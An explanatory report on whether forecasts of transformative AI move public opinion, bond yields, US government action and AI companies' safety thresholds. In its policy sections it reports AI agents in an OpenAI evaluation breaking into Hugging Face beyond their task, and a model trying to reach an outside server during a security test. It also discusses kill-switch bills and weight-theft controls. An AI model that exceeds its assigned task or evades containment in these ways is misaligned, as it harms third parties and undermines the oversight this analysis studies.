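| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a concern | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

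The pessimistic statement made people more likely to demand political action but no more willing to sign anything themselves. The effects on demand for intervention may look larger than Menon and Zhang's partly because each group had at least 2,650 people, enough to detect small differences. The statements also promised policies, whereas a date alone doesn't show what anyone could do about it.

The gap between intention and action was much larger than any of these effects. Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they would sign one of three petitions on Change.org, but only about 3% did. The survey's design may explain some of this gap, because the polling company allowed the link to appear only at the end, when people were ready to leave. But the researchers also made signing unusually easy by supplying the link and adding about 30 fake signatures to each petition beforehand, so that nobody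 would worry about standing out.

The researchers could not match the signatures to the statements people had read. Their conclusion that politicising AI reduces mobilisation therefore rests on what people said they would do, which in this case was a poor guide to what they did. The effects on policy preferences also seem to have been short-lived. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, they found no differences between the groups. By then, Donald Trump had won the US election and the German government had fallen, which may have made people forget what they had read about AI.

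Newer experiments address some of these gaps. Haslberger, Gingrich and Emmenegger, in *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?*, describe a study of 3,000 people in the United States and 3,000 in Germany that compares videos of expert predictions with a simulated encounter with AI as a co-worker or competitor. It could show whether people respond more to what experts tell them or to what they see for themselves. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered a trial with 1,500 people that records whether they opt in to learning new skills after watching a video about technology and work. Neither experiment varies the forecast date. A fuller test would vary both the date and its source, then check months later whether people had saved more, retrained or changed jobs.

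### Why belief should raise interest rates

Investors can act on a forecast within minutes, and market prices reflect their trades. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be much higher. They consider AI that raises world economic growth above 30% a year and AI that causes human extinction. People would have less reason to save if they expected to be far richer, and no reason if they expected to be dead, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

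The standard formula for the effect of growth is the Ramsey rule,

*r* = *ρ* + *γg*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, *g* is growth in consumption, and *γ* measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. With *ρ* at 1% and *γ* at 1, growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. Share prices are harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless, while fast growth would raise future profits but also raise the interest rate at which investors discount them.

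In support, Chow and colleagues show that higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation and that the data points are not independent. None of those economies grew at close to 30% a year, so the argument extends the relationship far beyond the range in which anyone has observed it.

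When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument online, 30- to 50-year real rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly underestimating it. By March 2026 the US 30-year real rate had risen to 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said this was within historical norms and that the rise since the pandemic probably had more to do with monetary policy. He did not think markets were predicting an imminent transformation "with any strong degree of confidence".

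That qualification allows for a lot of belief. Suppose investors using the formula above give an 80% chance to 2% growth for 30 years, and a 20% chance to 2% growth for 20 years followed by 30% growth for ten. A bond that pays a fixed real sum in 30 years is valuable in the first case and nearly worthless in the second, because everyone would then be about 30 times richer. Its price today is the average of the two values:

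0.8 × e^(−0.9) + 0.2 × e^(−3.7) ≈ 0.330.

This corresponds to a yield of 3.7% a year, compared with 3% if investors ruled out the boom. A 20% chance of the boom therefore adds only 0.7 points to the yield, about a fifth of the rise in long-term rates that Halperin describes since the depths of the pandemic. A 20% chance of extinction within the 30 years would have almost the same effect. At a 50% chance of the boom, the yield would reach 5.1%. Rates of 2.75% are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of a transformation within 30 years, but they don't show that investors consider the chance negligible.

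### What bond yields did when new models came out

Interest rates also depend on things other than AI, such as central banks and wars, so economists have also looked at how rates change when news about AI arrives. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bonds around the time of major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, using 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check whether this was chance, they repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same calendar years.

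They then sorted the releases by whether the median forecast date for the arrival of general AI on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, moved closer (17 releases) or further away (13 releases). The fall in yields was statistically significant only around the 17 releases where the date moved closer (*p* = 0.007 over a window of 15 trading days on each side, after a correction for testing many bonds at once).

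Thirty releases are a small sample. The pattern holds when any single date is removed, but removing certain combinations of two or three makes it statistically insignificant. Over the 15-day windows, larger shifts towards earlier Metaculus dates coincided with larger falls in yields, with a correlation of 0.50 for ten-year bonds. Over 30-day windows, the correlation was only 0.15. Yields also began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the releases. Some outsiders had early access to the models, which might explain this, but unrelated news might also explain it.

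Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't show that investors read timelines and believed them, because investors and Metaculus forecasters may have reacted separately to the same model releases. Yields also moved in the opposite direction to the one Chow and colleagues predict, and the implied changes in investors' expectations would be surprising responses to faster progress in AI. In the simplest version of Andrews and Farboodi's model, the average release either lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or cut the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points.

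Several economists have proposed ways good news about AI could lower yields. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Caleb Maresca, whose model treats households differently according to what they own. In that model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI could shift wealth towards people who own risky assets, leaving the households that set the price of safe bonds with less to spend in future and more reason to save. But in Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), a race to accumulate wealth before AI arrives pushes rates up. Whether yields rise or fall depends on which of these effects is stronger, and that can't be determined from yields alone.

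The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, written with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, questions whether falling Treasury yields mean that investors expect less growth. Investors may instead expect AI to improve the public finances, which would make government bonds safer. This probably doesn't fully explain the fall, because corporate bond yields also fell around the releases that brought Metaculus dates forward, and the cost of insuring against a US government default showed no clear pattern. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), by Björkegren, complicates the explanation further, finding that yields fell around releases of models that companies kept private but rose around releases of models that anyone could download.

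The original theory may also be incomplete. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI led to treatments that added decades of healthy life, for example, people might save more now to afford them, which would push yields down. Low yields are therefore weaker evidence of long timelines than they first seemed.

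In February 2026, an essay by Citrini, written as if from June 2028, spread widely online and may have moved share prices. It described companies replacing office workers with AI until consumer spending collapsed. The stock market fell at about the time the essay spread. Halperin took this as a sign of how far ahead investors look, although he was not convinced by the essay's economics. If investors did sell because of the essay, they may have been reacting more to a vivid scenario than to good evidence. A single coincidence in timing cannot show that the essay caused them to sell, which is why Andrews and Farboodi needed 30 dates.

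### Why people who believe a forecast may not act

Someone can believe that AI will take many jobs and still not know what to do about it. Often the claim doesn't include a date. Between 1983 and 2003, the US National Science Foundation asked the public in eight surveys whether computers and factory automation would create more jobs than they eliminated, without saying by when. GovAI's *Trend across time* calls this the question's chief ambiguity. A person who answered "no" might have been thinking of next year or the next generation, and only the first would be a reason to retrain now. Menon and Zhang gave exact years, so vague dates cannot explain their result. But they told readers only that AI threatened a wide range of professions, so each reader had to guess whether their own job was at risk.

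A worker may also have no response worth making. Suppose losing a job to AI would cost someone $100,000, and a $5,000 course would prevent a quarter of that loss. By the cost-loss rule, the course is worth taking if the chance of losing the job is above 20%. If the job will disappear so soon that the course could prevent only 4% of the loss, the course isn't worth taking even if the loss is certain. Petitions have a similar problem. One more signature almost never changes a law, so someone who believes the forecast completely may still not sign. Governments have far more options, so their failures to turn forecasts into policy need other explanations.

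Distrust can keep people from acting on a timeline, either because they doubt the expert who gives the date or because they accept the date but doubt whoever offers the remedy. Battiston and colleagues sorted people's arguments for and against intervention into categories that included mistrust of politicians and mistrust of AI companies. Someone who expects politicians to make things worse could become more worried about AI and less willing to support a new law.

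Investors have more ways to act, but a correct belief does not guarantee a profit. In the bond example, the 20% chance of a boom makes the bond worth about 19% less than if the boom were impossible. An investor who saw this before everyone else could bet against the bond, but might have to hold that bet for 20 years before the boom came or other investors changed their minds. An investor who bet on extinction could not collect even if they were right, because nobody would be alive. Prices can therefore fail to reflect what some well-informed investors believe.

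Survey experiments probably exaggerate a text's immediate effect, because they make people pay attention to something they might have ignored at home. But they usually present the text only once, whereas people who change their plans outside a study may have heard similar forecasts for months from colleagues, employers and the news. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that their survey could not track how people's views changed over time. They also questioned people in March 2024, when far fewer had seen AI do a substantial part of their own work. A forecast for 2030 might be more persuasive to someone who has since seen AI do that.

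## How governments respond to claims of imminent capability

For a government to act on a warning in time, the warning must reach an official who believes it and has the authority to respond. Someone must also have prepared a workable measure, and the government must carry it out before the capability arrives. A more credible forecast directly helps only to persuade the official.

### From warning to decision

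In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that the most serious mistakes in famous intelligence failures usually came from the leaders who received the information, not from the people who collected or analysed it. Evidence of a coming attack is nearly always ambiguous, so leaders can fit it to what they already expect. Betts also doubted that reforms could solve the problem. For example, officials who assume the worst about every threat spend heavily on responses and soon treat alerts as routine.

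Christoph Meyer and colleagues (2010), in *Recasting the Warning–Response Problem*, treat warnings of violent conflict as attempts to persuade. A warning's success depends partly on who gives it and on what the recipient already thinks and wants, so an accurate warning can fail because it came from the wrong person.

A warning can also fail for reasons unrelated to persuasion, as the MAUD reports did while Lyman Briggs kept them in his safe. A minister who believes a warning about AI may run a department with no power over AI companies. Another may have the power but no measure ready, and lose public support during the months it takes to draft one.

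A government's inaction is weak evidence that it disbelieved a forecast, because a timely response also depends on the other steps. If each of the five steps has an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the warning leads to a timely response about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Complete belief in the forecast would raise this to 41%. If the chance that the official has enough authority is only 20%, the overall figure falls to about 8%, and complete belief would raise it only to 10%.

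### The available responses

An official who thinks a warning is wrong can dismiss it, as the White House did with talk of imminent AGI in 2025. One who is unsure can order a study. A study costs little, so it makes sense even when the official has only slight belief in the warning, but it prevents no harm unless someone acts on it. Ordering one can also be a polite way to dismiss the warning. A study is more likely to be serious if it has a deadline and someone has to make a decision when it ends.

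Voluntary agreements can be quick because they need only the companies' consent, but companies can therefore refuse the terms they most dislike. A binding rule also covers unwilling companies, though it usually needs a legislature. The remaining option is to try to get the capability first, as the United States did with the atomic bomb, though this may bring the danger closer if the technology itself is the danger. The American government tried or considered all of these during 2026, sometimes several at once.

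### Washington after Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the company's tests showed it could find hidden software flaws faster than any person or existing tool. On 7 April Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve, called bank chief executives to the Treasury. According to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), they wanted to be sure banks were protecting themselves against Mythos and any similar models that followed.

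This response was unusually easy because Bessent and Powell had authority over banks, and the banks could start checking their software at once. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) quotes an interview in which Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting and noted that many of the executives were already in Washington.

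The meeting followed a demonstration of a model that already existed, but officials were also relying on a short-term forecast. Anthropic was letting only a small group of vetted companies use Mythos, for defence, so the danger to banks came mainly from the chance that someone else would soon build or steal a similar model. Holding back its own product was costly for Anthropic, which made its claim harder to dismiss as advertising.

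The Yale Journal on Regulation's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, which proposes a formal procedure for such meetings, says the heads of five banks attended. Officials can arrange a private briefing quickly, but it leaves out smaller banks, hospitals and utilities that may run the same software. It was also unclear who would check the banks' defences. In a letter to Bessent on 3 June, members of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) objected that the government had slashed its workforce of bank examiners just as models like Mythos were making attacks easier. They plainly disliked the Treasury's deregulation programme already, and Mythos may have given them another argument against it. But a department can do little with a warning if it no longer has the staff to act on it.

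Officials found it much harder to agree on rules for AI companies. On 6 May Hassett said the White House was studying an order that would require companies to prove new models safe before releasing them, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The Daily Signal's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* reports that officials had considered a draft requiring early government access to new models, and that some wanted to make a review a condition of federal contracts.

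President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but postponed it, saying he did not like "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). On 2 June he signed a weaker version, which directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model" (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. The order explicitly avoids compulsory licensing.

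Trump revoked President Biden's rules on AI safety reports on his first day in office. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) says the framework in Trump's new executive order closely resembles those rules, while Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* considers it more far-reaching. Biden's order required some companies to report their safety tests. Trump's order asks companies for the models themselves, which Biden's did not, but providing them is voluntary.

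The administration had abolished safety reviews, but it brought back a voluntary version eight weeks after the bank meeting. This is good evidence that the demonstration changed policy, especially since Hassett had linked the plan to models that find vulnerabilities. The evidence had reached the president's staff and several of them believed it, but it did not persuade Trump to force companies to take part, a pattern Betts would probably have recognised.

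### The July breach, the accord and the task force

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had asked them to attempt advanced hacking in an internal evaluation, but attacking another company was not part of the task. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

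Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not have covered the breach that drew so much attention to it. The bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing, but the Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. A covered system must also have earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year, so a new model could presumably be in use for months before the rules applied to it. Lieu and Moran acted so quickly after the breach that they had probably drafted much of the bill beforehand. Having a measure ready lets politicians act while people are paying attention, but they still have to check that it fits what happened. The bill was still in committee in late November.

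On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Officials and companies did not set dates for its main commitments until 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027.

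Of the events that could have prompted the accord, the July breach at Hugging Face matches its terms most closely. The companies promised controls to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as had happened there. In the weeks before the accord, Amodei had also called for a slowdown, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. The published commitments don't mention a date by which anyone expects a more dangerous capability.

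Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, using his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force has 120 days, until around 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) says the force will also look at how companies report AI incidents and how the government could respond better with its existing powers.

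The force has to complete a study by a deadline, but its stated purpose is to keep the United States ahead. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". The intelligence agencies he oversees had already sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. These agencies have expertise in cyberattacks and foreign rivals, and may take warnings about those more seriously than a warning that an American company could lose control of its own system.

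The Justice Department announced its own task force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force will coordinate prosecutions of people who misuse AI and advise on laws that avoid "burdensome regulation". Prosecutors usually act after someone has done harm, so the task force adds little protection against a capability that does not yet exist.

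Officials also played down at least one claim of danger. At the meeting on 3 December, members of the force and the companies repeated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries affecting cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This assessment could well be right, and it is more useful than a general dismissal because events can prove it wrong. However, some of the companies that repeated it had a commercial interest in reassuring people, and a threat that isn't immediate may still be imminent for organisations that need years to replace their encryption.

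### Testimony, letters and the new Congress

In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that he saw about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate their research and development by the end of 2028. Much of his five-minute statement, though, was about Hugging Face. He said that about a thousand agents had taken part, and that a company with automated research would have swarms hundreds of times larger.

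The incident made his forecast easier to imagine, but it is not much evidence that companies will automate research by 2028. It showed that agents sometimes pursue goals nobody gave them, which makes automated research more dangerous if it comes. A senator could accept everything Kokotajlo said about the breach and still think his timeline was much too short.

Kokotajlo recommended more transparency and a shift of computing power away from AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic use about half of their computing power for this research, and gave 10% as an example of a lower share. The case for more transparency hardly depends on his forecast date, since investigators had already struggled to find out what happened in July. He said METR had only six days on OpenAI's premises and could examine only one of several incidents. Cutting research computing by four-fifths would be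 far more expensive than increasing transparency, so senators would need to find the forecast much more credible to support it.

On 17 November Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton to urge a national effort on cyber defence. Their letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) published, justifies the urgency with four recent developments:

- AI had found serious flaws in PHP, software that millions of websites use.
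- Banks had found unauthorised AI agents in customers' accounts.
- Japanese companies had suffered a series of cyberattacks.
- A Chinese model had tried to connect to a server in China during a security test.

The first and last were researchers' findings, and the other two were incidents. The senators did not mention a forecast, or the report on Anthropic that METR had published 12 days earlier, which had changed many forecasters' predictions. That report was about the speed of AI research, so leaving it out doesn't show that the senators had rejected its findings. But they evidently thought they could make a strong case without predicting anything.

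They asked for a competition to shorten the time between finding a serious flaw and protecting the systems that contain it. They wrote that testing and installing a fix across connected systems can take weeks or months, so the 30-day review in Trump's June order may be too short even when it finds a problem. Faster repairs reduce the lead time a response needs, so they would help whether the next dangerous model arrived in six months or in five years.

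Some of the other proposals in November addressed a future capability. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* refers in its title to the danger of automated AI research, and its summary describes that danger as urgent enough for Congress to act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a bill on oversight of advanced AI, to add disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Trahan released an outline two weeks after METR's report. The report may have helped, but it was about acceleration that METR believed was already happening, so even here a measurement probably had more influence than a predicted date.

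People who believe a warning can still disagree about who should act on it. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. More than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Even so, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their work.

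The president's veto is a bigger obstacle. Overcoming a filibuster takes 60 votes in the Senate, while overriding a veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, an override would still need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants much stricter rules, thinks Congress can get around the veto in part by adding measures to must-pass bills, such as the defence budget, and by making company staff testify under oath. He thinks the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation built more support in Congress than anything else, and that winning over Trump or two-thirds of Congress will probably take something at least as shocking.

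That is a campaigner's judgement, but the events of 2026 mostly support it. Mythos led to the June order, the July breach preceded the Kill Switch Act by days, and timelines appeared mainly in testimony and in proposals that had not become law. Forecasts may still have had an indirect effect. Officials who had heard for years that AI would become good at hacking may have understood Mythos faster, though the public record would not show it.

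### Legal dates beside forecast dates

Lawmakers rarely base the deadlines in laws on when they expect a capability to arrive. The table lists some of the main deadlines alongside forecasts from earlier sections.

| Date | What is due or predicted | Type |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | Law |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum internal standards under the accord | Voluntary |
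| About 1 February 2027 | Report by the Super Intelligence Force | Study |
| 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher, unless developers slow down (Lifland and colleagues) | Forecast |
| December 2027 | The EU's first postponed duties for high-risk AI | Law |
| 2028 | Audits under Illinois law | Law |
| August 2028 | The EU's remaining postponed duties for high-risk AI | Law |
| September 2028 | 25% chance of fully automated AI research (Greenblatt) | Forecast |
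| End of 2028 | About 50% chance of automated AI research (Kokotajlo) | Forecast |
| 2039 | Roughly 20% chance of AGI (Forecasting Research Institute's experts) | Forecast |

If Lifland and colleagues are right, only the New York law and the voluntary standards are sure to start before the capability that most worries these forecasters. By the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, every law in the table will probably be in force for many years before AGI. A legislator who trusted Lifland and colleagues would think the EU had made a serious mistake by postponing the duties it places on companies, while one who trusted the Institute might be glad that companies had more time to prepare.

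A law can also take effect on time without addressing the capability that was forecast. The EU's high-risk duties cover AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. They could protect people from a biased recruitment system, but they wouldn't stop a company from automating its own research. Restoring the 2026 start date would therefore have done little about the capability in the near-term forecasts.

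How much a delay matters depends on which forecast the government believes. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that automated research would arrive in the 27 months to the end of 2028. If the monthly chance is constant, there is about a 10% chance that it arrives during the force's 120-day study. If Congress and federal agencies then took 18 months to pass and implement a law, the chance that the law would come too late would be about 43%. The same calculation with the Forecasting Research Institute's figure for AGI gives about 3%. The study is a fairly small part of the delay on any of these assumptions, so officials could reduce the risk more by drafting measures during it.

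### Why forecasts rarely reach policy strategy

In *Powerless Predictions*, an essay from spring 2025, Leicht argues that AI forecasters have had a lot of attention but little influence on strategy. Some organisations produce detailed timelines and others campaign for laws, but he thinks almost nobody works out what the timelines imply for the campaigns. He rejects the idea that this work happens in secret, because past campaigns would then have shown more foresight.

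Leicht blames this gap for several defeats. AI safety campaigners in 2023 did not foresee that growing commercial use would turn governments against their proposals, or that their closeness to one political party would put their gains at risk when the other took power. They also supported rules based on the computing power used to train a model, which became a less precise guide to its abilities. He adds that some of them exaggerated near-term harms and lost credibility when those harms did not appear.

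Most of these were failures to predict politics, not technology. Even with a perfect forecast of AI capabilities, nobody could have known who would win an election or which bill a governor would veto. Leicht is more convincing when he says that campaigners can achieve much only in the short periods after events such as a major misuse of AI. In that case, a forecast is useful even if its exact date is wrong, because it can help people judge what kind of event will come and what politicians will want when it does.

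Leicht proposes that each organisation bet on one course of events. A group that expects AI to destroy jobs before it causes a catastrophe should build alliances with unions now, because when the jobs disappear, politicians will listen to whoever already has a record on the subject. A group that guesses wrong may become irrelevant.

Suppose four scenarios are equally likely. A generalist group that prepares a little for each has a 10% chance of leading the response, whichever one occurs. A specialist group that prepares for only one has a 60% chance if that one occurs and no chance otherwise, or 15% overall. If four specialists each prepare for a different scenario, there is a 60% chance that one of them leads the response, compared with about 34% for four generalists whose chances are independent. But if all four specialists prepare for the same scenario, none of them can lead the response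 if any of the other three occurs. Leicht recognises this danger, which is serious because AI safety groups tend to share funders and read the same forecasts.

Wiblin thinks people should prepare for almost any kind of shock. He thinks the weeks after the next shock could be the most important in AI policy, and wants good legislation drafted beforehand. He expects many more politicians to be involved by then, most of them knowing little about AI, and thinks the public might demand a simple measure such as a ban on superintelligence. A draft that suits today's experts could therefore be hard to pass, and a law that Congress passes in anger could easily fail to address the problem.

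### Planning for capabilities instead of dates

A government has to deal with whichever future arrives, so it can't plan for only one, as a campaign group can. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes that governments work out what they would need to be able to do in many different crises, instead of trying to rank AI threats by likelihood. "Capability" here means a power of the government, such as cutting off a dangerous model's access to computers.

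Influenza was at the top of Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Britain's pandemic plans did not allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms, as happened with COVID-19. Britain's risk assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. If a threat is three years away and the response takes more than two years to build, the threat enters the assessment too late.

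The method begins with scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks that use AI, and cyberattacks that use AI. Within each class, the planners vary three features, such as whether anyone intends the harm, so that the scenarios differ as much as possible. They then ask whether each of 65 government capabilities would help in a given scenario, whether the government could use it without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. Finally, they rate each capability's effectiveness and side effects and look for capabilities that would be valuable in many scenarios.

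One of their scenarios is an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented computers. Even without knowing when this might happen, a government can ask who would detect it, which agency would take charge, and what legal power would allow officials to shut the computers down. The same questions are worth asking about the laws in the table. New York can require companies to report incidents from January, but a report is useful only if the people who receive it can act on it.

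In a trial of the method, Mengesha and colleagues found that coordinating institutions and acting jointly with other countries did best under most decision rules. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated had no substitute, so a government that lacked any one of them could fail. They also judged that all but one of the 13 would be hard for governments to improvise in a crisis. They acknowledge that these results are very tentative, because they rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities themselves, at most twice each.

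Planners who avoid forecasts still have to set priorities. If they give every scenario equal weight, their priorities depend on which scenarios they choose. An American planning exercise in the 2000s used 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, so the capabilities it recommended leaned heavily towards countering terrorism. Planners could correct this by weighting scenarios by probability, but that would require the forecasts they were trying to avoid.

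Mengesha and colleagues also say that their method does not determine when a government should invest. This hardly matters for cheap measures. The United States could name a lead agency for each kind of AI crisis now, whichever timeline its officials believe. But before it pays for an expensive capability that takes three years to build, it has to judge how likely the crisis is to come before the capability is ready, and how much it would lose by waiting.

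## AI companies' rules for acting before proof

Several AI companies have tried to avoid arguing about when a dangerous capability will arrive. They have instead promised to apply particular safeguards if a model turns out to have it. A full conditional commitment of this kind names a dangerous capability (the capability threshold), a test for it, and a safeguard the company must have in place once a model reaches the threshold. It also sets a lower early-warning level at which the company starts to prepare.

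OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

### Measurements in place of dates

Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2040 can both accept a commitment to have safeguards in place if a model reaches a given threshold. The first expects the company to need the safeguards soon, while the second expects the commitment to demand almost nothing of the company for years. They can disagree about the timeline as long as they agree on whether a given model has reached the threshold.

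In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected that the argument relied on a small staff survey with too few answer options, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests supported it and nobody had reported such automation. Disputes about current capabilities are easier to resolve than disputes about dates, since a company can repeat a survey with more people, but nobody can check a forecast for 2040 before then.

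Timelines still matter when a company sets its early-warning level. Suppose a safeguard takes six months to build, the threshold is a score of 80 on some test, and scores rise 2 points a month. The early-warning level should be 68 or lower. If the company tests only every three months, a model could pass 68 just after a test, so the level should be 62. If the rate of progress then doubles, scores will rise from 62 to 80 in four and a half months, and the company may not notice until six weeks before the threshold. An early-warning level therefore depends on a forecast of how fast scores will rise, even if nobody has written it down.

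In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) give the example of Google, which reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. They argue that governments, academics and civil society should help set and oversee such thresholds because everyone bears the risk.

### Who has to prove what

Precautionary activation means applying a safeguard because a company can't rule out a dangerous capability, before anyone has shown that the model has it. This shifts the burden of proof, so the company must prove safety to go without the safeguard. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that a model could help a novice make a weapon, and it requires 95% confidence to consider anything proved. It would apply the safeguard under this rule, but would release the model with ordinary protections if it had to prove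 danger first. The two rules lead to different decisions whenever the probability of danger is between 5% and 95%.

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied in 2025 put the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe. When Anthropic first used this rule, it explained that it had to strengthen its safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold or if it had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" one. Neither that phrase nor OpenAI's "cannot rule out" specifies a probability, so two companies could use the same words and act at very different levels of risk.

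### From Claude Opus 4 to GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic first activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4, out of concern that the model might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In its report on the decision, Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3, but could not rule it out because Opus 4 had done clearly better on key tests than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

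Anthropic had also relied on a short-term forecast. When it released Sonnet 3.7, it decided that the model did not need ASL-3 protections but that a near-future model might, so it began preparing them. Starting early gave it time to build them, and it later used test results to decide when to turn them on.

The protections included classifiers, programs that check conversations in real time and block help with these weapons. Anthropic also put in place more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. If the weights filled one terabyte and the limit were 10 megabytes a second, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy them, which would give security staff time to notice. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was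 below the threshold.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as High in biology. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose to be cautious. In February 2026 it gave a similar reason for treating GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as its first High model in cybersecurity.

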